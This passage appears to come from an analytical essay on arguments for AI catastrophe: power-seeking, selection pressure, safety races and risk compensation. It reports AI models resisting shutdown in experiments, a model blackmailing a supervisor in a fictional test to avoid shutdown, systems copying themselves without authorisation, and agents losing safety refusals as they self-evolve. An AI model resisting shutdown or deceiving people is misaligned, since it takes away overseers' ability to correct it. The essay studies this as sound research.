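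Defenders can reply that this already assumes some success in alignment. An agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi can infer from an urgent request that somebody may be about to stop it, but it has no reason to cooperate. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much a system will care about people after imperfect training. Cappelen and colleagues, who think the overall danger is high, are sympathetic to the idea that AI systems might want power without wanting it enough to cause extinction. States also seek power, but they may value the welfare of people in other states to some extent. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

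Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, are trying to remove the incentive to resist shutdown by training agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Their training rewards an agent for making each possible length equally likely and for doing as well as possible given the run's length. In simple grid games where they collected coins, the agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

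Thorstad argues that this method has a high alignment tax, which he calls a safety tax. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or press a button to extend the game and collect 100. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100 coins, while the neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness gives both agents the maximum score, because it compares the coins an agent collects only with the most it could collect in a game of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

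The tax would be much smaller for agents that have no control over how long they run. It would be largest for agents meant to keep working on long projects, so their developers would have the strongest reason to avoid the method.

### What current systems have done

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 leading models would resist being shut down. They gave each model a series of maths problems and had it use a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the model learned that the next use of the command would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

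When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate of resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when they explained that this applied even if it interrupted the task, but only 2% of the time when they said the instruction took priority over all others. A team at Google DeepMind later tested three leading models and eliminated the resistance by explaining that the way to shut down was to keep using the command. Resistance also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them.

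The last result is hard to reconcile with a strong desire to survive, since a model with that desire should resist replacement most strongly. Ambiguous instructions better explain much of the behaviour. The experiment still shows that a task can give a model reason to avoid shutdown even if no one trained it to value survival. It cannot show what a model would do if its actions were about to cause a catastrophe, because nothing in the experiment was dangerous. The models date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to later models.

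Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This shows that a system with information about a person may use it to avoid being shut down. But the researchers supplied both the threat of shutdown and the material for blackmail, so the test is poor evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

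Even an attack outside a fictional scenario would be hard to interpret. Suppose many agents in a security test broke into another company's computers to find out how the test was scored. They would be seeking access and information as a means to an ordinary goal, and pursuing that goal would have led them to harm outsiders.

Learning how a test is scored is a much narrower aim than controlling people, and agents that pursued it would not show that agents with most other goals would do the same. If the agents could influence each other, they would also not count as independent evidence.

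Shutdown tests also don't establish whether systems protect their goals. If a model reasoned during training about how to keep its goals, the timing problem would matter less in practice, because the model would be doing so whether or not rationality required it. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what causes its behaviour.

### Applying the test

The argument from instrumental convergence to human disempowerment has four main premises:

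1. Power and resources help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
2. Developers will build capable agents that pursue goals over long periods.
3. Some of these agents will care too little about people, or about staying under human control, to give up a chance of power.
4. Some of them will have a good enough chance of gaining power over people for the attempt to be worth the cost.

The theorems support the premise that power is useful. They will remain true wherever their conditions hold, whatever researchers discover, and the informal version of the premise is about as secure. The premise that developers will build capable agents is based on a trend they have strong incentives to continue. The premise about what those agents will care about mostly reflects present ignorance, and the premise about their chances of gaining power depends on the defences and rivals they will face.

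If researchers solved alignment, developers could give an agent a goal that included accepting shutdown and leaving control with people. The agent might still find resources useful, but it would not take them in ways its developers had ruled out. The prediction that actual systems will seek power over people therefore gets the technical verdict "defeated" if every developer of capable agents adopts the solution, and "weakened" if some don't because they find its alignment tax too high. A technical discovery that only made agents more capable would strengthen the prediction by bringing them closer to near-absolute power.

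A political discovery wouldn't change the agents' goals, but it could restrict what agents may control, keep dangerous ones out of use, or help governments stop them sooner. Each would make seeking power less likely to succeed, so the political verdict is "weakened". The narrower claim that power is useful for most goals survives both kinds of discovery, but it doesn't predict a catastrophe by itself.

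Incomplete adoption matters because aligning one developer's system doesn't change the goals of other developers' systems. If several aligned systems are at least as capable as an unaligned one, they may be able to restrain it. In the robot example, raising the risk of destruction from zero to 90% cut the share of goals that favoured resistance from 75% to 7.5%. But an unaligned system that is far more capable than the aligned ones may face little risk and have a real chance of gaining near-absolute power.

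Aligned systems may also need more power to protect people from unaligned ones. Bostrom admits that the presence of several powerful agents complicates instrumental convergence in ways nobody fully understands. Power does not always put agents in conflict. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has complete power over the order. But agents with opposed goals that will not defer to one another cannot all have that much power, and a system that holds back for people's sake may lose ground to systems that do not.

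## Whether selection favours AI systems that do not serve people

If restrained AI systems lose ground to ruthless ones, ruthless systems will become more common even if no system wants power and no developer wants that result. This argument from selection pressure does not depend on assumptions about how an agent reasons. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), finds it strange that debates about AI neglect it. Natural selection has produced selfish and aggressive creatures, and it also works in computers. Instrumental convergence, he thinks, rests on contested assumptions about intelligence and motivation. Boudry still doubts that selection will make AI dangerous, because people control most of that selection.

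### Hendrycks's three conditions

The best-known version of the argument comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin considered sufficient for natural selection:

- Variation: individuals differ. Companies, armies and private users want different things from AI, so they will run systems with different goals and limits.
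- Retention (inheritance): later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers copy and adapt old systems, and even when they train a new one from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training environments.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others. Customers buy more of some products, and rivals imitate the successful ones.

These conditions don't determine which traits will spread, so Hendrycks uses competition to explain which ones will. One company might tell its AI agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has all the law-abiding agent's options and a few others, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it. He expects the same of agents that deceive people, gain influence or avoid shutdown. He calls such traits selfish because they help a system spread at others' expense, whether or not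 it intends any harm. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, similarly spreads without malice by making an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it and become the fluke's next host.

Hendrycks expects readers to object that nobody knows how future AI will work. He answers that people predicted eclipses without fully understanding gravity, and that Darwin's theory came long before anyone knew about DNA. The mathematics of selection supports him here. The Price equation, which he cites, gives the change in the average value of any trait from one generation to the next, and it does not mention genes:

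Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

In this case, z is 1 for a system that serves people and 0 for one that does not. Each system leaves w copies in the next generation, Δz is the average difference in z between a system and its copies, and a bar marks an average over the population. The covariance term measures selection, and it is negative if systems that serve people leave fewer copies than those that do not. The other term measures faulty inheritance.

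Suppose half of all systems serve people and leave one copy each on average, while the rest leave 1.02. Selection then lowers the share that serve people by about half a percentage point in one generation. If 1% of the copies of systems that serve people also lose the trait, the share falls by another half point. Slightly faulty copying can therefore lower the share as much as a small competitive disadvantage does.

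The equation will hold for AI designs that nobody has invented yet. But it cannot show whether serving people helps or hinders a system's spread, just as Alchian's reasoning about firms could not show which road had the petrol stations.

Hendrycks argues that even if some developers build altruistic AI systems, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. He accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this.

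### How fast a small advantage spreads

Suppose an unaligned variant makes up 1% of all AI systems and grows faster than the aligned ones by a fraction s in each generation. The ratio of unaligned to aligned systems starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1 + s each time. For the variant to reach 99%, the ratio has to become 99 to 1, which is a rise of 99², or 9,801. The number of generations this takes is

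n = ln 9,801 / ln(1 + s)

An advantage of 2% gives about 464 generations, and one of 10% gives about 96. With no advantage, the variant's share stays at 1%, apart from chance fluctuations.

How long this takes depends on the length of a generation. If each generation is a yearly model release, 464 generations take more than four centuries. If users revise and copy their agents every day, the same number takes about fifteen months. Hendrycks thinks AI systems that redesign themselves could eventually go through many generations in minutes.

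The unaligned variant's advantage also has to last. Suppose the aligned systems grow more slowly because of a 2% alignment tax, and researchers reduce that tax by 1% of its remaining value each generation. The unaligned variant's share then rises from 1% to about 7% and levels off. Hendrycks's argument therefore depends on a lasting alignment tax as well as variation, and Lewontin's conditions do not guarantee one.

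Current safety methods do seem to reduce performance. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of agents that improve themselves, reports that safety training measurably reduces a model's reasoning performance. It concludes that "safety is costly, and evolution optimizes costs away". The claim about evolution is general, but the claim that safety is costly describes the methods researchers have today.

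### Breeding AI as people breed dogs

Lewontin's conditions also hold for dogs, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because people have killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich use this comparison to argue that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI development meets the minimal conditions, but his prediction of selfishness relies on cases such as liver flukes, where nobody decides which animals reproduce.

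Boudry and Friederich think that whether selection favours AI systems that do not serve people depends on who controls the systems' reproduction. GPT-5 exists because people decided what to build, test and release, not because GPT-4 made slightly altered copies of itself that competed in the wild. Developers also understand something about their designs and borrow improvements from each other, so AI can change in large, deliberate steps. Developers will presumably try to weed out systems that show signs of deception or power-seeking. But AI selected by people could still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI for killing.

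A competitive market might still push developers towards dangerous designs that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich respond by citing the history of aviation and nuclear energy. Airlines compete hard, but passengers demand safety, and companies investigate every accident. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear energy became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced, although early critics predicted that competition would erode reactor safety. In both industries, regulation, liability law and public demand gave companies reason to make their products safer.

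AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its inner workings are obscure. Boudry and Friederich reply that plant breeders managed without knowing the molecular basis of inheritance, although their potatoes sometimes turned out poisonous. This comparison is less reassuring than they suggest, because breeders and airlines can tell what they need to fix when a potato makes people ill or a plane crashes. A deceptive AI system might behave well whenever its developers test it, so they might not find out that anything needs fixing.

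Boudry and Friederich argue that deception cannot explain how selfishness first arose, because a system would already have to be selfish to hide its motives for selfish reasons. That is a fair objection to a purely evolutionary explanation of selfishness. But if faulty training produced a selfish system, its ability to deceive could still protect it from the people trying to select against it.

Their objection shows that Hendrycks needs evidence about what people reward when they choose between AI systems, but it does not refute the mathematics of selection.

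### Who else does the selecting

People other than developers also choose among AI systems. *Evolvable AI*, by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. The three think the comparison with dogs gives false comfort, and Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* responds to them.

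One of their objections is that anyone can copy and modify a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A company may select for docility, but platforms may then select for whatever keeps users engaged, and criminals for whatever evades filters. Boudry replies that countless medieval farmers bred crops without any central plan, and that selection by people with different tastes should make it less likely that one selfish type of AI wins everywhere. He accepts that some people will breed harmful AI, but compares it to cigarettes, whose harm comes from their makers' pursuit of profit rather than from blind evolution.

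Boudry concedes a good deal with the cigarette comparison. If platforms keep choosing AI that harms its users, the users are no better off because the choice was deliberate. He has a good answer to the claim that AI will evolve a will of its own, but not to the broader claim that selection can favour AI that does not serve people.

Müller and colleagues also point out that breeding sheep for wool doesn't help the sheep escape, whereas selecting AI for intelligence might help it escape. Boudry answers that chess programs now far outplay grandmasters and are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for self-preservation must come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But a chess program can only choose moves in a game. In the shutdown tests, models such as o3 avoided shutdown although nobody had bred them to survive. Unclear instructions explain much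 of that behaviour, however.

Boudry thinks competition is already improving alignment, because laboratories retrain models that misbehave and newer models do better on alignment tests. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) doubt that testing can settle this. Testers of a complex system can observe only how it behaves, so they may miss a rare catastrophic failure.

Both sides agree that AI systems reproducing without human supervision would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close this is. Müller and colleagues' main example of a technique moving towards it is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it and tests the result. Boudry notes that people wrote the tests, so this is still breeding. Müller and colleagues cite studies from 2025 and 2026 in which AI systems copied themselves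 without being explicitly told to, or exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies. They say this ability did not evolve but could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

Getting rid of such copies could make the survivors harder to remove. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of *Evolvable AI*, compares imperfect control to antibiotics, which leave the most resistant bacteria alive. Suppose each purge deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only half of a variant that is good at hiding, and the survivors multiply again before the next purge. The ratio of variant to ordinary copies then rises fiftyfold with each purge. A variant that starts as one copy in a million would make up about 11% of the population after three purges and 86% after four.

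Boudry accepts that imperfect purges of AI systems would favour the systems that evade them. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He sees an existential risk only if one system could improve itself too quickly for anyone to respond.

### Experiments with markets and audiences

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested what selection does to AI agents when nobody trains them. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their written instructions. For 25 rounds, they solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents lost 500 units for each mistake, so they had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In another, they paid nothing for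 mistakes but one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Agents that ran out of money went bankrupt. A new agent replaced each one, using a reworded copy of the instructions of an agent chosen at random from the five most profitable survivors.

Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% where mistakes cost money. Where tokens cost money, it fell from 37% to 10%, and the agents wrote about half as much. The agents were not paid to be wrong, but those that wrote less did less of their working on the page and made more mistakes. They knew nothing about the payment rules and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not have been scheming. In a comparison group, where the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That rise was not statistically significant, but it makes it unlikely that rewording alone caused the fall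 where tokens cost money.

The experiment supports Boudry and Friederich because the market that rewarded accuracy produced accurate agents. It also supports Hendrycks because selection for low cost removed a useful trait that nobody had tried to remove. If honesty or caution uses extra tokens, selection could remove them too in a market where customers do not check for them.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over an audience. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people with different backgrounds, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version. In a second method, they also trained it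 to predict what the audience had thought of both versions. Another model, GPT-4o, checked how often the messages were misleading or harmful. With the second method, the rates changed as follows:

| Behaviour | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
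| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models were told to stay truthful. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts. The study's figure of a 188.6% increase in disinformation is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in Qwen's posts. Real people also said the trained Llama's product description would make them more likely to buy than the original Llama's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%.

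It is less clear whether the dishonesty caused the success. When El and Zou trained Qwen only on winning sales pitches, its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but it beat the version without this training only 50.08% of the time. At least some of the increase may be a side effect of training that gave Qwen no competitive advantage.

The training resembled a market in that messages competed for approval and the winners shaped the next version of the model. But there was only one round of training, with no population of rival models over many generations. The simulated customers never received the product. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. A real buyer who found otherwise might return the case and leave a bad review, and American consumer law forbids deceptive selling. The experiment therefore shows what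 happens when only first impressions count. Those conditions are closer to elections and social media, where people may never learn that a message was false, than to repeat sales of a product they can inspect.

### Agents that modify themselves

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes three processes: selection among existing variants, inheritance of learned improvements, and a search for improvements that agents direct themselves. Pilgrim and colleagues studied selection. Agents that modify themselves mostly inherit what they have learned, so they can lose their safeguards without being outcompeted.

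*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found large losses of this kind. In one test, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of software repairs and wrote down strategies that had helped. Before the repair work, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. Afterwards, with its notes available and its weights unchanged, it refused 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

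Shao and colleagues measured the safety of models that learned by setting themselves coding problems and solving them. They tested every ten steps over 200 steps and found that safety gradually declined. They also gave seven leading models records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often copied responses that had earned good feedback, even when those responses did not suit the new case. When one user had been shot, a medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

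These results are weak evidence for a lasting alignment tax, because no safe agent competed with an unsafe one. They are much better evidence of faulty inheritance, the other term in the Price equation. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* calculates that if compliance with safety rules falls by 1% in each generation, it is 40% lower after 50 generations (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). A developer who checked only for large sudden drops would miss this decline. The survey also describes research in which alignment seemed manageable until it reached a threshold and then collapsed.

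The calculation assumes that nobody repairs the damage. If developers fully restored an agent's safeguards every ten generations, compliance would never fall by more than about 10%. According to the survey, the pressure favours capability over safety when developers leave safety out of the criteria for success. Developers can include safety in those criteria if they can measure it.

### Which discoveries would defeat the argument

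Developers have strong incentives to continue the trends of variation and inheritance among AI systems. The claim that serving people slows a system's spread depends partly on incentives and partly on what researchers do not yet know. Hendrycks also has to assume that nobody will effectively control which systems spread. The Price equation will hold whatever researchers discover, but it cannot by itself predict which traits will spread.

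If a technical discovery let developers align AI systems with no added expense or loss of performance, systems that disobey their owners would lose their advantage. Even if some developers ignored the discovery, their systems would gain nothing from being unaligned. In the growth calculation, an unaligned variant would stay at 1%. The technical verdict on the claim that selection will produce AI its owners cannot control is therefore "defeated", as long as nothing else makes disobedient systems spread faster.

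Free alignment would help owners much more than it would help everyone else. An AI sales agent that misleads customers on its owner's instructions is aligned in the narrow sense. If lying increases sales, sellers who use such agents will still grow faster than honest ones. The claim that selection favours AI that harms people other than its owners therefore gets the technical verdict "survives".

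Another technical discovery would be a way to copy goals exactly. Computers already copy files almost perfectly, so the difficult part is keeping an agent's goals the same while it learns. Solving this would stop the kind of erosion that Shao and colleagues found, but it would also preserve bad goals, and it would not stop selection between systems that started with different goals. The discovery would defeat the argument only if every line of systems began with goals that served people. Otherwise the verdict is "weakened".

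Controlling which AI systems people may copy is mainly a political problem, though inspectors would need technical ways to find unauthorised copies. The HUN-REN Centre's summary calls for central human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) reply that regulators first need a measurable way to decide which systems require such control. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that examines the whole system around a model, including whether that system has what it needs to evolve.

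Regulators could also make selection favour aligned systems without controlling every copy. If an unaligned variant grows 2% faster per generation, but fines and lost licences cut its numbers by 3%, its numbers relative to aligned systems are multiplied by 1.02 × 0.97 ≈ 0.989 each generation, so its share shrinks. The political verdict is "defeated" if control is complete or the penalties reliably outweigh the advantage. It is "weakened" if some systems can copy themselves where regulators cannot reach them, because imperfect control would favour the ones that hide best. If only one country imposed such penalties, it would slow its own developers while unaligned variants kept their advantage abroad.

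## Whether competition cancels gains in safety

Competition could cancel the benefit of a safety discovery even if no unaligned system ever outgrows an aligned one. When powerful AI becomes less dangerous to build, rival developers may build it faster or release systems they would otherwise have held back. Economists call this risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each step safer. If developers always took enough extra risk to offset each safety gain, progress in alignment research would never make anyone safer.

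### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

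A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity between teams. If e is 0, teams do not care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
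2. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it expects to gain seε/μ.
3. It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and its AI is now less likely to work if it does. It therefore expects to lose ε/n.
4. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if μ is at least en.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. If μ is 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

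| Teams and enmity | Know nothing | Know their own capability | Know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These races are more dangerous when there are more teams or more enmity between them, and safer when teams don't know where they stand. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners, while a team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether doing so would change the result.

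The highest score always wins in this model. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck affect the outcome, so a state that leads by k wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)), where m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1 and an 88% chance if m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Public information is safer than private information unless the race is very decisive, because states that learn they are far behind stop cutting corners.

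Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as an example of private information going wrong. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. The case fits the model, but they chose it as an illustration, so it is not an independent test.

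In *Racing to the Precipice*, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If it instead lowers the score by t units, where t is the alignment tax, dividing every score by t does not change who wins and gives the original game with μ/t in place of μ. Halving the tax therefore has the same effect as doubling μ. For two teams with e = 1, this cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to zero if they know nothing, and from 67% to 42% if they know everything. Lowering the tax always helps in this model, because teams gain less by leaving safety out.

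### When safety research leads developers to take more risk

Research can also make a given level of performance less dangerous, which tempts developers to aim for a higher level. In the simplest case, the chance of disaster is speed divided by safety knowledge:

R = v / K

Doubling knowledge lowers the risk only if developers less than double their speed. For example, if speed is 10 and knowledge is 100, the risk is 10%. If knowledge rises to 200, the risk is 5% at the same speed, 7.5% at a speed of 15, 10% at 20 and 12.5% at 25. The formula doesn't predict how much developers will speed up, which depends on what they gain by it.

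Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors in which companies choose a point on a curve that shows how much safety they can have at each level of performance. A discovery raises the curve, and companies may then give up some of the new safety for more performance. Seatbelts and bicycle helmets usually keep most of their benefit even if people respond by taking more risks, but competition gives AI companies a stronger reason to trade away the gain, and they may trade away all of it.

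Companies can offset a safety improvement only if they have room to raise performance. A reckless company already working at the limit of what is practical has little room, so any safety improvement reduces its risk. Small improvements are least reliable at reducing risk among fairly careful companies, which have been holding performance back. Risk can even rise above its original level, but only if the improvement applies at every level of performance and the contest has a particular mathematical form. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. The model leaves out safety research that raises the limit on performance, which would let even reckless companies offset some of the gain in safety.

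Risk rises more easily in the model from *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022). Two states gain technical knowledge at random times. Until one of them has mastered the technology, each can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy the most capable version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind may choose to wait, and above about 20% the leader may too. Research that cut the chance per attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore make the race more likely to end in disaster.

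A single choice shows why. Suppose disaster costs a state 1 and losing the race costs it 0.3. A cautious version has a 2% chance of disaster and otherwise loses half the time, so its expected cost is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.17

A powerful version has a 20% chance of disaster and only a 10% chance of losing otherwise, for an expected cost of about 0.22. The state therefore chooses the cautious version, which has a 2% chance of disaster. If researchers then cut the powerful version's chance of disaster to 12%, its expected cost falls to about 0.15, and the state switches to it, raising the risk of disaster it takes from 2% to 12%.

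Now suppose that the harm from losing is 0.6. The state prefers the powerful version even at a 20% chance of disaster, so the same research cuts its risk from 20% to 12%. This matches an odd finding by Stafford and colleagues that, although enmity never makes a race safer, safety research is more likely to help bitter rivals, because they are already using their most dangerous technology. Between milder rivals, only a larger improvement reduces risk. In the example, research that cut the powerful version's chance of disaster below 2% would make the state safer than it was at the start.

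### Safety research during the race

Developers also keep learning about safety while they compete. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The danger at each moment depends on how capable the systems are and how fast they are improving, and safety knowledge S multiplies that danger by e⁻ˢ. A year of safety research at the normal rate adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

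If the three companies race, they get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all follow a common rule on how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and does not offer it as an estimate, so the comparison matters more than the figures.

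Requiring every company to use 25% of its computing power for safety, instead of 5%, would lower the chance only from 75% to 53.6%. In the model, five times as much computing power makes safety research about 62% faster, whereas the common rule gives researchers 51 more months.

A discovery could do more than extra spending. If one halved the danger at every stage and the companies kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 50%. The companies would have less reason to be patient, because a month's delay would prevent only half as much danger as before, but they could not speed up by much. Under Gan's formulas, putting 95% of computing power into capability research instead of 50% shortens the period only from 18 months to about 14.6. The companies would lose about 0.3 units of safety knowledge, and the chance of catastrophe would be at most about 60%, so speeding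 up would cancel only part of the discovery's benefit.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that the kind of safety progress also matters. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold advances at a steady rate. Disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it ends both firms' profits. The firms race if the danger above the threshold is low, keep pace with the threshold if the danger is high, and may do either in between.

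Research that advances the threshold faster therefore encourages restraint, but research that makes it less dangerous to be above the threshold can lead the firms to race. If that danger is low enough, racing remains an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing course alone) even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. The firms would then pull ahead of safety only slowly.

### Whether partial safety postpones a worse failure

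Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne, two of the three philosophers behind the survival stories, have also argued with Josh Dever that safety work may be harmful in itself. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to help her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so giving it to her would be irresponsible. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

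1. AI will certainly suffer a safety failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that nobody should make AI safer. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion is implausible, and they think it is hard to escape. Competition supports the third premise. They note that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, which will speed up the development of dangerous systems.

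Safety measures that make AI less likely to fail each year can raise the expected damage if failures become more damaging over time. Suppose a failure in the first year would do 1 unit of damage, and the damage a failure would do grows by 10% a year. If AI has a 20% chance of failing each year, the expected damage from the first failure is about 1.7 units. If safety measures halve the yearly chance to 10%, the expected damage rises to 10 units, because the first failure tends to come later, when it does more damage.

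The calculation changes if researchers find a complete solution after ten years, everyone adopts it, and no failures happen after that. In that case, halving the yearly chance of failure lowers the expected damage from about 1.2 units to 0.96, because a failure is less likely before the solution arrives. Whether partial safety helps therefore depends on whether it delays failure long enough for a better solution to arrive.

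Cappelen and colleagues call people who expect safety to improve faster than danger "optimists", and they doubt that this can happen. They point out, as *AI Survival Stories* also does, that any safeguard can fail. They also argue that near-perfect safety requires very fine control, while causing damage does not. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI was powerful enough. These are good reasons to doubt that safety will be perfect, but they do not show that failure is certain, as the first premise requires.

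Another reply is to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues accept that ordinary measures, such as antiviral drugs against an AI-made virus, can be worthwhile, but they doubt that such measures could stay reliable against ever more powerful systems. They concede that some measures both prevent a fall and soften it. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher and also let her catch herself on the way down, so a fall from higher up might do less harm.

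Another reply is that later failures matter too. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much larger, but you should obviously still save it. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but answer that later AI disasters are neither certain nor independent of earlier ones. This is a fair answer, but defenders of the argument must then estimate how safety measures affect all later harm, which is much harder than predicting the first failure.

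### Racing despite shared ruin

It seems natural to expect that a large enough danger would stop the race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not if everyone shares the ruin. Two states can deploy AI worth V at a cost of I. The AI is aligned with probability π, and if it is not, both states lose D. The state that deploys second gets a share S of the value. The expected payoffs are:

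Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The ruin term, (1 − π)D, is the same for both, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is above

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

But deploying is better than having no AI at all only if V is above

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

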